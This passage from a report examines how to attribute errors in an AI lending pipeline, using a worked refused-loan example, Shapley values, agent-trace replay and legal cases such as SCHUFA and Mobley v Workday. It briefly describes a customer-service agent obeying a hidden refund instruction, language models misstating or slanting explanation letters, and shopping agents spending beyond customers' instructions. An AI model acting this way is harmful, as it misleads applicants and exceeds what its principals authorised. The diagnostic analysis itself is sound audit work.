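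*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a more elaborate system on activations from a larger Qwen model. The system identified the right step in 45.4% of the shorter Who&When runs and 33.3% of the longer ones. It reached 91.4% on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, but it had trained on other runs from that benchmark, and each failure there comes from one error that researchers inserted into a recorded run. Real failures can involve several mistakes, or a check that the agent never made. The lower scores are probably a better guide for a lender without a large collection of labelled failures.

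High scores can also come from how people label the failures. In the customer-service runs that Naagarajan and Streif studied, many agents gave up. No single step had made success impossible, so the labelling rule put the fault where the agent gave up, usually near the end. On three sets of these runs, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time without reading anything. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures.

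Simple rules of this kind do much worse on Who&When, where always naming the first, middle or last step is right in at most 16% of cases. Naagarajan and Streif report that more flexible rules that ignore the content do better, but the published systems with the largest leads still beat them. An investigator can use the best 2026 methods to decide where to look first. But these methods still name the wrong step in about half of the shorter runs and most of the longer ones, so a lender should not file a model's answer as its own finding.

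### Changing one step and running the rest

An investigator can test a suspected cause by changing it and running the case again. *CausalFlow* (2026) keeps the steps before the suspected one, replaces that step with a corrected version, and reruns everything after it. It tries several corrections and counts the step as a cause of the failure if any of them leads to success.

One success is a lenient standard for a system that varies by chance. If 5% of unchanged reruns would succeed anyway, ten attempts at correcting an irrelevant step have a 40% chance of producing at least one success. Shah instead runs each version many times and compares how often the bad outcome occurs, with confidence intervals. The software can make five kinds of change:

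- redraw the agent's decision at a step without changing anything else
- force a particular action
- replace a tool's result
- edit the history the agent receives
- switch to another model from that step on

Redrawing an early decision also redraws all the later ones, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore picks the point of commitment, the latest step at which redrawing still significantly improves the outcome. In one example, a customer-service agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey, and then calls the refund tool. Redrawing the decision can still prevent the refund, so the decision is the cause and the tool call only carries it out.

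Shah tested the method on small artificial systems with known causes, and it found those causes. The method does not yet cover real tools with side effects. A lender that carelessly reran an agent could send the applicant another letter, so replays should use saved or simulated tool results.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp add two requirements. The lender should also run the case unchanged from the same restored state, so that it can separate the effect of its edit from the effect of restoring the run. It should also be clear about what it changed. Correcting a figure in the agent's history shows how the agent responds to the corrected figure, but does not undo anything the agent already did because of the wrong one. To measure the full effect of an error, the lender has to restart the run from before the error happened.

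### The loan agent's trace

The lender's instructions told the agent to collect evidence of income and debts, obtain a score and route the case. A shortened trace of the refused application might look like this:

| Step | Agent's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the payslip reader | Monthly income: 2,400 |
| 2 | Read the debts and payment record in the application file | Monthly debt payments: 1,260; missed payments: 1 |
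| 3 | Request last month's bank feed | Deposits: 4,200 |
| 4 | Call the classifier with 2,400, 1,260 and 1 | Score: 37.5 |
| 5 | Route the case to refusal | Refusal recorded; no approval requested |
| 6 | Call the letter writer | Letter sent |

If the trace is complete and its hashes match, it proves that the reader returned $2,400 and that the agent received the bank data before it called the classifier. The agent still passed the classifier the payslip figure and did not refer the case to staff, although the recorded list of tools included one for doing so. Nobody approved the refusal. The trace also shows that the classifier was not at fault, because it correctly scored the figures it received.

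Deposits of $4,200 are hard to reconcile with gross pay of $2,400, and a careful loan officer would have looked at the payslip again. But the trace does not prove that the applicant earns $4,200, because deposits can include a transfer from a relative and wages usually arrive after tax.

It is unclear why the agent made no comparison. The full messages could partly explain this. If software removed the bank figure to shorten the history before step 4, the model could not have used it. If the figure was there, the model may have treated pay and deposits as unrelated, or relied on the payslip reader because its output was labelled "income". It may also have followed instructions that did not include a comparison. The model's stated reasoning might point to one of these explanations, but the lender would have to test it.

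The stated source of a claim can affect whether a model corrects it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers presented the same wrong claim either as the model's own thought or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Changing the label changed the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points.

The lender could test the possible reasons by restoring the state just before step 4 and running the case 20 times with each change. The results in this table are invented to show how to read such a test.

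| Change | Refused | Sent to staff | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Payslip figure corrected to 4,200 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Bank figure removed | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Payslip figure labelled as the applicant's own claim | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| New instruction to refer the case if the figures differ by more than a tenth | 2 | 18 | 0 |

Correcting the payslip figure reverses the decision every time, so the refusal depended on the misreading. Removing the bank figure makes almost no difference, which suggests it had little or no influence on the agent. The new label increases referrals from one to four, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The new instruction clearly increases referrals, to 18 in 20 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 70% to 97%, compared with 1% to 24% for the unchanged runs.

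The lender could reasonably conclude that the right instruction would probably have prevented this refusal. It could fix the fault without knowing what happened inside the model when that instruction was missing. The two remaining refusals are a reason to have ordinary software compare the two figures, because it would do so every time.

Which step caused the refusal depends on how "cause" is defined. By the Who&When standard, it is step 1, the earliest mistake whose correction leads to approval. Naagarajan and Streif look for the first change to the records that makes the right outcome impossible, which would be step 5 if a recorded refusal is final. Shah resamples the agent's decisions to find the point of commitment, but that method might identify no step here, because the agent nearly always refuses as long as the payslip result stays at $2,400. The investigator has to replace that result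 to see its effect.

The refusal also needed two faults, the misreading and the missing comparison. Assuming staff would have caught the error if the agent had referred the case, correcting either fault would have prevented the refusal. Each fault therefore looks fully responsible when the investigator tests it alone, and the two shares add up to 200%. Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values. Starting from a run with neither fault, the refusal appears only when the second fault is added. Each fault comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 50%. A lender that blamed only the payslip reader and replaced it would still have an agent that passes contradictory figures to the classifier.

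## Joining explanations across a pipeline

Suppose the lender has an error rate for its payslip reader, Shapley values for its classifier, a trace for its agent and a check that the letter matches the reason codes. Each could be accurate, and together they could still fail to explain why the lender refused someone who earns $4,200 a month.

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) argues that the way parts combine needs its own explanation. In its example, one part of a medical model computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure. Someone who understands both parts still doesn't know whether the model adds the two risks or multiplies them. The paper therefore requires a stated claim about each combination, with evidence for it. In the loan pipeline, the claim that joins the reader to the classifier is that the income on the form equals the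 gross pay on the payslip, which is false for this applicant.

### One applicant, two incomes

The Shapley values for the refusal compared the applicant with a reference applicant who earns $4,000, pays $800 towards debts, has missed no payments and scores 80. The table shows the same calculation with the applicant's true income.

| | Recorded income of $2,400 | True income of $4,200 |
|---|---|---|
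| Income | −17.2 | +1.2 |
| Debt | −15.3 | −11.2 |
| Missed payments | −10 | −10 |
| Total | −42.5 | −20 |
| Score | 37.5 | 60 |
| Result | refusal | approval |

Income changes from the largest reason for the refusal to a small factor in the applicant's favour. Raising income from $4,000 to $4,200 adds 1.0 point when debts are $800 and 1.5 points when they are $1,260, an average of +1.2. The value of −17.2 and the reason "Income insufficient" were faithful to the classifier's calculation, which used an income of $2,400, but the reason was false of the applicant. The better reason code, "Excessive obligations in relation to income", has the same defect, because the applicant spends 30% of income on debt, not 52.5%.

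The misreading lowered the score by 22.5 points, but only 18.4 of them appear under income. The lender recorded the debts correctly, but the other 4.1 points appear under debt because the same payments take up a larger share of a smaller income. Staff who find a wrong input should therefore recalculate every contribution, not just the one for that input.

A faithfulness test would not catch the mistake. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines the common procedure of choosing reasons by their Shapley values, and restates it as a score for refusal notices. A notice scores well if its reasons account for most of the gap between the applicant and an approved reference applicant. A notice that named the debt-to-income ratio and the missed payment would account for all 42.5 points and get the highest possible score, even though the applicant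 should have been approved.

The applicant can catch the mistake only if the letter includes something they can check against what they already know, such as the recorded income or the $3,600 threshold. A reason code alone would not help. The statement "Income lowered your score by 17.2 points" would not help either, because the applicant does not know the reference applicant's income.

Printing the recorded income reveals errors more dependably than giving the threshold. An applicant who earned $3,400 would see nothing wrong with a threshold of $3,600, but would notice that a recorded income of $2,400 was wrong. Neither helps with inputs that applicants cannot check, such as a fraud score bought from another company.

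### How hand-offs fail

In the refused loan, the explanation of the score depends on an input that is itself unexplained. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) makes the general point that later stages depend on earlier ones, so people who cannot understand a model's inputs cannot understand an explanation expressed in those inputs. The lender can check all its cases for signs of this problem by searching the records for classifier inputs that came from another model and have no link to a document, or link to a document with a different figure.

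An agent can also choose which cases and which evidence reach the classifier. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the agent closes 60 applications as incomplete. The classifier's explanations cover only the other 940. A validator might find nothing wrong with them, even if the agent asked some applicants for a missing payslip and closed the applications of others without asking for one. The lender can detect this unequal treatment by comparing the number of applications received with the number scored, then checking the traces for similar applicants whom the agent treated differently. The refused loan has a milder version of the problem. The agent requested the bank feed, but the classifier has no input for it, so no explanation of the score could include the deposits of $4,200.

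A language model can reword the reason for a credit decision until it means something else. "Excessive obligations in relation to income" might become "your debts are too high for your income" in a first draft and "you have too much debt" in a shorter one. Each change looks harmless, but the final version leaves out income, which the applicant needs to check. The change in meaning is visible only if the lender keeps the reason code, every draft and the final letter together.

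The change can be much larger. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a small language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, the four strongest influences on a credit score and asked for a short explanation. In one case they audited, the model described three factors as increasing the risk when the attributions showed them reducing it. This happened even though the prompt limited the model to the main influences and they had turned off random sampling. They conclude that lenders have to check the text after the model writes it. One case from a model this small doesn't show how often current models make this mistake, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the rate.

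Pratama and Tseng partly blame unstable attributions, because income raised the predicted risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest. This split may be less worrying than they suggest, since their method compares each applicant with a sample of others, and about half of any group earns more than its typical member. The split does mean that a language model cannot guess from general knowledge whether income helped or hurt a particular applicant.

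*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a check that would catch such reversals. A language model extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from the text, and the system compares them with the original SHAP table. However, a letter that correctly repeated the −17.2 for income would pass, because the misreading happens before the check begins.

A language model that rewords an explanation can also treat groups unequally, even when the classifier does not. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain classifiers' unfavourable decisions in credit, education and employment. The classifiers never received protected attributes such as sex or race. When the language models received these attributes, they explained less to some groups or described them more negatively. These tended to be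 groups that have faced discrimination or negative stereotypes. Withholding the attributes removed most of those differences. Particular feature values also triggered false statements, which were more common for some groups. Withholding the attributes did not remove these statements, but using a more faithful model did. A lender can test whether a protected attribute affects its letters by generating a letter twice with only that attribute changed.

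Finally, a reviewer may see only the part of the pipeline that software can explain. If a loan officer's screen shows a chart of Shapley values but not the payslip or the bank feed, the officer can confirm that 37.5 follows from the recorded figures and approve the refusal. One warning sign is an approval with no record that the officer opened either document. Another is an officer who confirms nearly every refusal, including those where the deposits contradict the recorded income.

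### Explaining the chain as a whole

Several methods cover more than one component. Each answers a different question, so their results for the refused loan differ but do not contradict one another.

| Method | Question | Result for the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Passing Shapley values back | How much did each original input contribute to the gap from the reference applicant? | Payslip −17.2, debts −15.3, missed payment −10 |
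| End-to-end perturbation | What happens if an original document changes? | A correctly read payslip for $4,000 raises the score to 58.5 |
| Attribution to components | How many points did each component's error cost? | Payslip reader 22.5, others 0 |
| Provenance graph | Which records led to the decision? | Payslip, recorded income of $2,400, score of 37.5, refusal |

### Passing Shapley values back

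Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, consider a bank whose model uses a credit score from another company. Explaining the bank's model alone would reveal that the credit score mattered, but not what lay behind it. Their rule divides the credit score's contribution among the inputs to that score:

contribution of input j = (j's effect on the credit score ÷ total difference in the credit score) × the credit score's contribution to the bank's rating

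Both differences are measured from the same reference applicant. Suppose an applicant's credit score is 40 points below the reference applicant's, 30 because of a late payment and 10 because of a short credit history. If the lower credit score reduces the bank's rating by eight points, six of those points are attributed to the late payment and two to the short history.

The team tested the rule on a simulated lender that combined a fraud score and a credit score with its own data. The explanation replaced the two opaque scores with facts such as how recently an applicant had fallen behind on payments. The companies would have to share only the contributions, not their models. The method was also far faster than rerunning the whole chain many times.

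The companies must cooperate and use the same reference applicants, and the contributions at each stage must add up to the difference in that stage's output. Chen and colleagues warn that their method may lack some guarantees of exact Shapley values. They suggest that an exact method or a readable model, where feasible, may be more appropriate for high-stakes decisions.

In the refused loan, the rule would pass the whole −17.2 points for income back to the payslip, although the payslip shows more pay than the reference applicant's. The recorded income is $1,600 below the reference income. An analyst who knew the true income could explain this gap as an $1,800 misreading partly offset by $200 of extra pay. The misreading would then receive −19.3 points and the extra pay +2.1. But the lender can separate the two only after finding the error. If the reference applicant earned $2,400, the same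 as the recorded income, the rule would pass nothing back, even though the misreading caused the refusal.

The rule also needs a number at every hand-off. An income copied by a language model meets this requirement, but a refusal letter does not, nor does an agent's choice between refusing an application and sending it to staff. The lender could replace the agent's choice with the probability of each action, but the result would then describe the agent's tendencies rather than the action it took.

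### Changing the original documents

End-to-end perturbation treats the whole pipeline as one function. The analyst changes an original document, reruns the pipeline and compares the results. Pratama and Tseng did this for the numerical part of their system, in which a small neural network combines the predictions of five other models into a score. They point out that explaining only one of the five would describe a model that does not make the decision. The language model ran after the score was computed, so their attributions did not cover it.

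In the loan pipeline, the analyst could replace the applicant's payslip with one showing a lower income of $4,000. If the reader copied it correctly, the score would rise from 37.5 to 58.5 and the agent would presumably approve the loan. A lower income should never help, so this result would expose a fault upstream of the classifier that the analyst could not find by changing only the classifier's recorded income.

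Random sampling makes such results harder to interpret. Suppose the reader misreads $4,200 as $2,400 in one run out of ten. The average score is then 57.75, which is enough for approval, and income's average contribution is only −0.6. These figures correctly describe how the pipeline usually treats this payslip, but they do not explain the refusal.

Sampling can also stop Shapley values from adding up to the total they are meant to explain. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) explains that the calculation uses the result for each combination of inputs several times, sometimes adding it and sometimes subtracting it. These additions and subtractions cancel out only if the result is the same each time.

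Income and debt together account for −32.5 points. The calculation uses the score for the applicant's income with the reference debts twice, adding it to find income's contribution and then subtracting it to find debt's. If the reader returns $4,200 for the second use and $2,400 every other time, the two contributions add up to −39.6. Storing the first result and reusing it restores the correct total, but Naudot and colleagues caution that this makes the model look less random than it is.

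To explain a particular refusal, the lender should use the income recorded in the trace, because the decision was based on that figure. The lender can report separately how often the reader returns a different income.

An agent is also harder to explain because it may react to the change. If the analyst removes the payslip, the agent might request another one or send the case to staff, leaving no score to compare. The analyst can instead measure the share of runs that end in refusal. Three documents can be kept or removed in eight combinations, so running each combination 20 times would take 160 runs to explain one decision.

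### Attributing the error to components

Financial firms already have to work out which of several linked models caused a bad forecast. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes the usual approach, which is to replace each model's prediction with the actual outcome, one model at a time. The paper shows that the error attributed to each model depends on the order of replacement. In its example, a firm predicts 16 sales at $2 each but makes 10 sales at $1, so its forecast is $22 too high. Correcting the price first attributes $16 of the error to price, while correcting the volume first attributes only $10 to it. Averaging over both orders gives the Shapley values, $13 for price and $9 for volume. Mei and Lin both work at JPMorgan Chase but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

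For the refused loan, replacing the reader's $2,400 with $4,200 recovers all 22.5 lost points, so the order of corrections makes no difference. Order would matter if the lender had also recorded the debts wrongly. If the debts were really $840 a month, the correct score would be 70, and either error alone would still leave at least the 55 points needed for approval. Both errors together would lower the score to 37.5, and the loan would be refused. The Shapley values assign 18.75 of the lost points to the income error and 13.75 to the debt error, but they don't show that the refusal required both errors.

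This method requires knowing the correct output of every component. In Mei and Lin's pipeline, one model predicts how much a bank loses when a borrower defaults. Borrowers who repay have no true figure, so Mei and Lin assign the model no error in those cases. The correct output is harder to define for a refusal letter or an agent's next action, because several versions can be acceptable. Mei and Lin also extend the method to forecasts that average many random simulations, by averaging the attributions. This suits those forecasts, but not a refusal that came from a single run.

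Similar methods for groups of AI agents make their own assumptions. *MACIE* (2025) compares outcomes with different sets of agents active. If the lender switched off its payslip reader, it would have no income figure to score and would have to choose a substitute, such as having staff read the payslips. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) links its method to ordinary Shapley values when agents solve separate parts of a problem and their outputs do not interact, but most components in the loan pipeline work on another component's output.

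The number of times an agent calls a tool cannot replace any of these measures. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026) distinguishes a system's preference for a component from the component's contribution to the results. The loan agent may call the payslip reader in every case, but the tool would add little for applicants whose employers send payroll data directly.

### Following the records

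A provenance graph links each record to the records and actions that produced it. In *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020) worked with Britain's data protection regulator to build one for a simulated lender. They used PROV, a web standard for describing data, activities and the people, organisations or software responsible for them. Their software searched the graph and used the results to fill in written answers to questions such as "Where did you get those data about me?" The software covered eight of the thirteen types of explanation they had identified.

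One of their examples shows how much a graph can leave out. The model estimated a 35% chance that an applicant would not repay and recommended approval. The lender's rules sent every case between 20% and 50% to a loan officer, who refused the loan in a decision the team simulated. The graph links the refusal to the officer, the recommendation, the application and the credit records, but does not explain why the officer disagreed with the model. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that the model remains a black box and that data passed to it may not have influenced the decision.

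Such a graph also depends on every component recording its hand-offs consistently. When a stage produces sampled text, the graph contains the text but not how likely another run was to produce different text. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) points out that ordinary provenance records the path an agent took but not why the agent chose it. The review proposes recording the model call, its input, the decision rule, the resulting action and the consequences. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the PROV standard to agents' prompts, responses and decisions, but a classifier may have no prompt, so the review calls for a record that suits both agents and classifiers.

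*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between influence and support across whole agent runs, a distinction that also matters for citations. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests the complete chain of provenance, so a lender cannot yet rely on published scores to choose a tool for this purpose.

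In the refused loan, the payslip influenced the recorded income of $2,400 but contradicts it, and the bank feed also suggests the figure is wrong. If the lender recorded contradictions as well as influences, it could search for every refusal based on a figure that a document contradicts. The search would find this case without anyone already knowing the applicant's true income.

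## Who answers for the part that cannot be explained

Once the lender finds the refusal that its own documents contradict, someone has to decide who was at fault. The classifier's owner can produce Shapley values and show that the score followed from the recorded figures. Nobody can say why the payslip reader swapped two digits. Zhu and colleagues warn that when an agent's reasoning is opaque, auditing it and holding anyone accountable become harder, especially in regulated fields. The worry rests on an argument with three premises:

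1. Holding someone to account requires a reason that others can demand and contest.
2. Only some components of a pipeline give such a reason.
3. When something goes wrong, blame settles on a component that gives one, or on the nearest person.

The conclusion is that the opaque component, and the firm that supplied it, will escape.

### Reasons for relying on a model

The first premise resembles a standard definition from political science. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to others, who can question them, judge them and impose consequences.

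On that definition, it is a person or a firm whose conduct needs justifying. Why the model wrote $2,400 is a different question from why the lender relied on a figure that nobody had checked, and much of the argument's force comes from treating them as one. If a clerk had swapped the digits when typing the income, nobody would expect the lender to explain what happened in the clerk's brain. A supervisor would ask how often clerks made such mistakes and what the lender did to catch them, and a lender can answer both questions about a language model too.

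When a language model makes a judgement, such as recommending that a lender refuse a borderline applicant, the lender has to justify the refusal. Saying that the model is usually right does not explain why this applicant was refused.

### Outputs that people can check

The second premise is true of the loan pipeline. The classifier produces reasons for its output, the agent's trace contains some, and the payslip reader produces none. But the applicant can contest the payslip reader's output without being given a reason for it, as long as the letter includes the recorded income.

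This works when there is a fact to compare with the output. It fails for a bought-in fraud score or a language model's opinion that a business plan looks weak. The accountability problem is therefore worse for opaque components whose individual outputs nobody can check.

### Blame and the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, gives the best-known version of the third premise. The term compares a human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation. Elish discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Many accounts stressed the pilots' errors, although years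 of automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

A loan officer who had to confirm each refusal from the score alone could easily end up in the same position, with their name on the refusal of someone who earned $4,200.

Elish's cases show that this happens, but not how often. Claimants sometimes pursue the supplier instead of the nearest people, as a job applicant did in the *Mobley* lawsuit described below. In the refused loan, the explained component would not be blamed either, since its explanation shows that it was not at fault. The first person blamed would be the applicant, whose debts the letter describes as excessive.

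### Many hands

An older problem supports the conclusion that the opaque part escapes accountability. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say which of them is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) and added other obstacles to accountability, including people's habit of blaming the computer and the practice of claiming ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it.

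In the loan case, everyone has a fair excuse. The reader's vendor disclosed an error rate. The agent team's instructions called for collecting evidence and did not mention comparing it. The classifier's owner can prove that the arithmetic was right. These excuses can all be true and still leave nobody responsible for the refusal. Explaining why the reader swapped the digits would not change that, because catching the error was not part of anyone's job.

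Responsibility is harder to assign when the people involved work for different firms. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh (2023) observe that data and services often pass through several organisations, each of which depends on others it does not control. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a participant cannot see along the chain. The lender might know which vendor supplies its reader, but not that the vendor rents the underlying model from another company, which replaced the model last month.

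### Liability without an explanation

A claimant can often win without an explanation of how the harm happened. Strict liability makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product even if the producer was careful, and Nissenbaum proposed it for consumer software. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

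Data protection law also applies to results. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and an income figure of $2,400 is inaccurate regardless of how it came about. The lender, as the controller, is responsible for demonstrating that it complies.

This objection defeats the argument as a general claim, but liability for outcomes also has limits. The directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so a refused loan alone would not qualify. Nor is a refusal necessarily wrongful, since lenders are supposed to turn down people who are unlikely to repay. To show that this refusal was wrong, someone has to compare the recorded income with the true one. A fraud score allows no such comparison, so a claimant needs either reasons or statistics about many applicants. In both cases, someone must first suspect a mistake.

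The remaining, narrower problem concerns outputs that nobody can check individually and suppliers that the affected person never deals with. Courts and legislators have responded mainly by extending duties to other firms in the supply chain.

### A score that counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to pay. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to intervene, and OQ went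 to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. It feared a gap in protection if the answer was no. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not have the information.

The Court of Justice agreed. It held that a credit agency's automated score is an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with the person, as the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. The law firm TLT notes that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

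SCHUFA's defence in effect repeated the conclusion of the accountability argument. The Court rejected it and placed the duty to explain on the firm that had the information. The later *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling settled what such a firm has to disclose. But the SCHUFA judgment leaves unclear how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. If a lender weighs the score against other evidence, the agency might fall outside the ruling, and the applicant would face the same accountability gap as before. Even an agency with a duty to explain a score cannot do so if its own staff do not understand the model.

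If the loan classifier belonged to a credit agency and the lender refused everyone who scored below 55, the agency would probably owe the applicant an explanation. The payslip reader's vendor probably would not, because the ruling concerned a probability about someone's ability to pay, and the $2,400 is a figure copied from the payslip. The gap is also smaller for the payslip reader, since the lender has the payslip and can correct the figure itself.

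### When a deployer becomes a provider

The AI Act divides its duties between provider and deployer, but a firm's role can change. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

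The last situation is the most likely in a pipeline. If a vendor sells a general tool for reading documents and the lender builds it into a system that assesses creditworthiness, the lender would probably become the provider of that system. It would then have to write technical documentation covering a component it cannot inspect.

The original provider normally has to cooperate by supplying information and technical access. But it has no such duty under this provision if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A vendor could therefore write "not for credit decisions" in its terms, and a lender that ignored the warning would have to meet all of the duties without the vendor's help.

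Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers that specifies the information, access and assistance the provider needs. Many free and open-source components are exempt. A lender has the most bargaining power before it signs, so it should settle these terms before it builds the pipeline. For instance, the agreement could require the vendor to announce every model change and to rerun a disputed payslip through the model version that first read it.

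### Suing the software vendor

American courts are considering a similar question in employment law. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Derek Mobley applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring platform. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Mobley, who is African American, over forty and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

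Workday replied that it was a software vendor, while the laws in question covered employers and employment agencies. The court dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it, according to the law firm Proskauer. Before ruling on the amended complaint, the court asked both sides whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a tool that rejected everyone who had attended a historically Black college. The employment law blog Workforce Bulletin reproduces this hypothetical question. The concern, similar to the one in SCHUFA, is that employers might not know what the tool did and the vendor might fall outside the law.

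In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Lin reasoned that employers cannot avoid liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring. Mobley had plausibly alleged that customers had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview. Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency and the claim of intentional discrimination, but she allowed the disparate impact claims, which do not depend on intent, to proceed.

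That ruling did not decide whether Workday's tools were biased, because at that early stage a court assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true. In June 2026 a federal judge also let claims under California law proceed because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

The current dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse nationwide classes that could include millions, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports from the filings. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

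Workday argues that it made none of the decisions, that each customer chooses and configures the features, and that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also compares applicants' results at 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature with those at nearly 500 that had not. Applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups. This doesn't rule out a substantial difference in rejection rates, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway.

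The applicants can make a disparate impact claim without explaining how the software ranks people. They may still lose as a group because they lack records showing that it ranked them at all. The case suggests that a missing log can protect a supplier more than an opaque model does.

*Mobley* concerns employment law and is not binding in credit cases. But Regulation B's definition of a creditor includes those who regularly participate in credit decisions, so a vendor whose AI agent refused applicants on a lender's behalf might face a similar argument.

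### Terms that put the loss on the customer

Contracts can also move responsibility towards the people with the least information. In late 2026, several large American banks changed their rules for AI agents that customers use to manage their accounts. *Bankerna*, an article in the Swedish outlet Realtid (Colliander, 2026), reports that since 24 November, Wells Fargo's online banking terms have made customers responsible for what outside agents do with their accounts, even when the agents make mistakes.

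Other banks have restricted the agents themselves. Citi does not let them log in or make transactions, and JPMorgan Chase plans to block them (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America is limiting their access while it works out who is liable for payments that an agent authorises. It wants a person to give approval before any money leaves an account.

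The banks' argument is reasonable because, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out, a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the customer authorised. However, most customers cannot see why their agent overspent either. A contract term that makes customers pay leaves them with the loss regardless of who could have prevented it, and the agent's developer may bear none of it.

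On 7 December 2026, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* described reports that regulators were examining whether banks were unfairly trying to shift liability. The next day, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* covered the state's inquiry. Neither article reports a finding against a bank. According to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, lawyers expect AI agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

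The argument for such terms would be much weaker in the loan case, because the applicant did not choose or instruct the lender's agent, and Regulation B places its duties on the creditor.

### Models that the firm did not build

A lender that answers for a vendor's model may know little about it. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, about half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because of third-party models. The firms assessed themselves, and those that claimed full understanding may have overestimated it. Vendors can be reluctant to explain how they built or trained a proprietary model, and most financial firms lack the money and computing power to build their own language models.

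Model risk guidelines generally set the same requirements for models a firm buys as for those it builds, but regulators differ on what to do when information is missing. Under the 2011 US guidance, which the agencies replaced in April 2026, a bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis, which tests how outputs respond to changed inputs, and on comparisons with other models. Japan's guidelines allow for cases where validators have to work from the best available information. In the United Arab Emirates, a firm that does not fully understand a third-party model must treat it as unfit for purpose.

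The Emirati rule gives vendors a strong reason to disclose more, since they lose the sale if they don't. Read literally, though, it would exclude every large language model, because even the developers do not fully understand how their models produce a given text. The Japanese approach is more practical but puts less pressure on vendors to disclose anything, since there may be very little information available.

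Neither approach distinguishes outputs that a firm can check from those it cannot. The Emirati rule would bar the payslip reader, even though the lender can compare every figure with a payslip. A flexible rule might admit an opaque fraud score after a few sensitivity tests, even though nobody could tell whether it was right about a particular applicant. It would make more sense to accept limited understanding where the firm can check individual outputs, and to demand much more from the vendor where it cannot.

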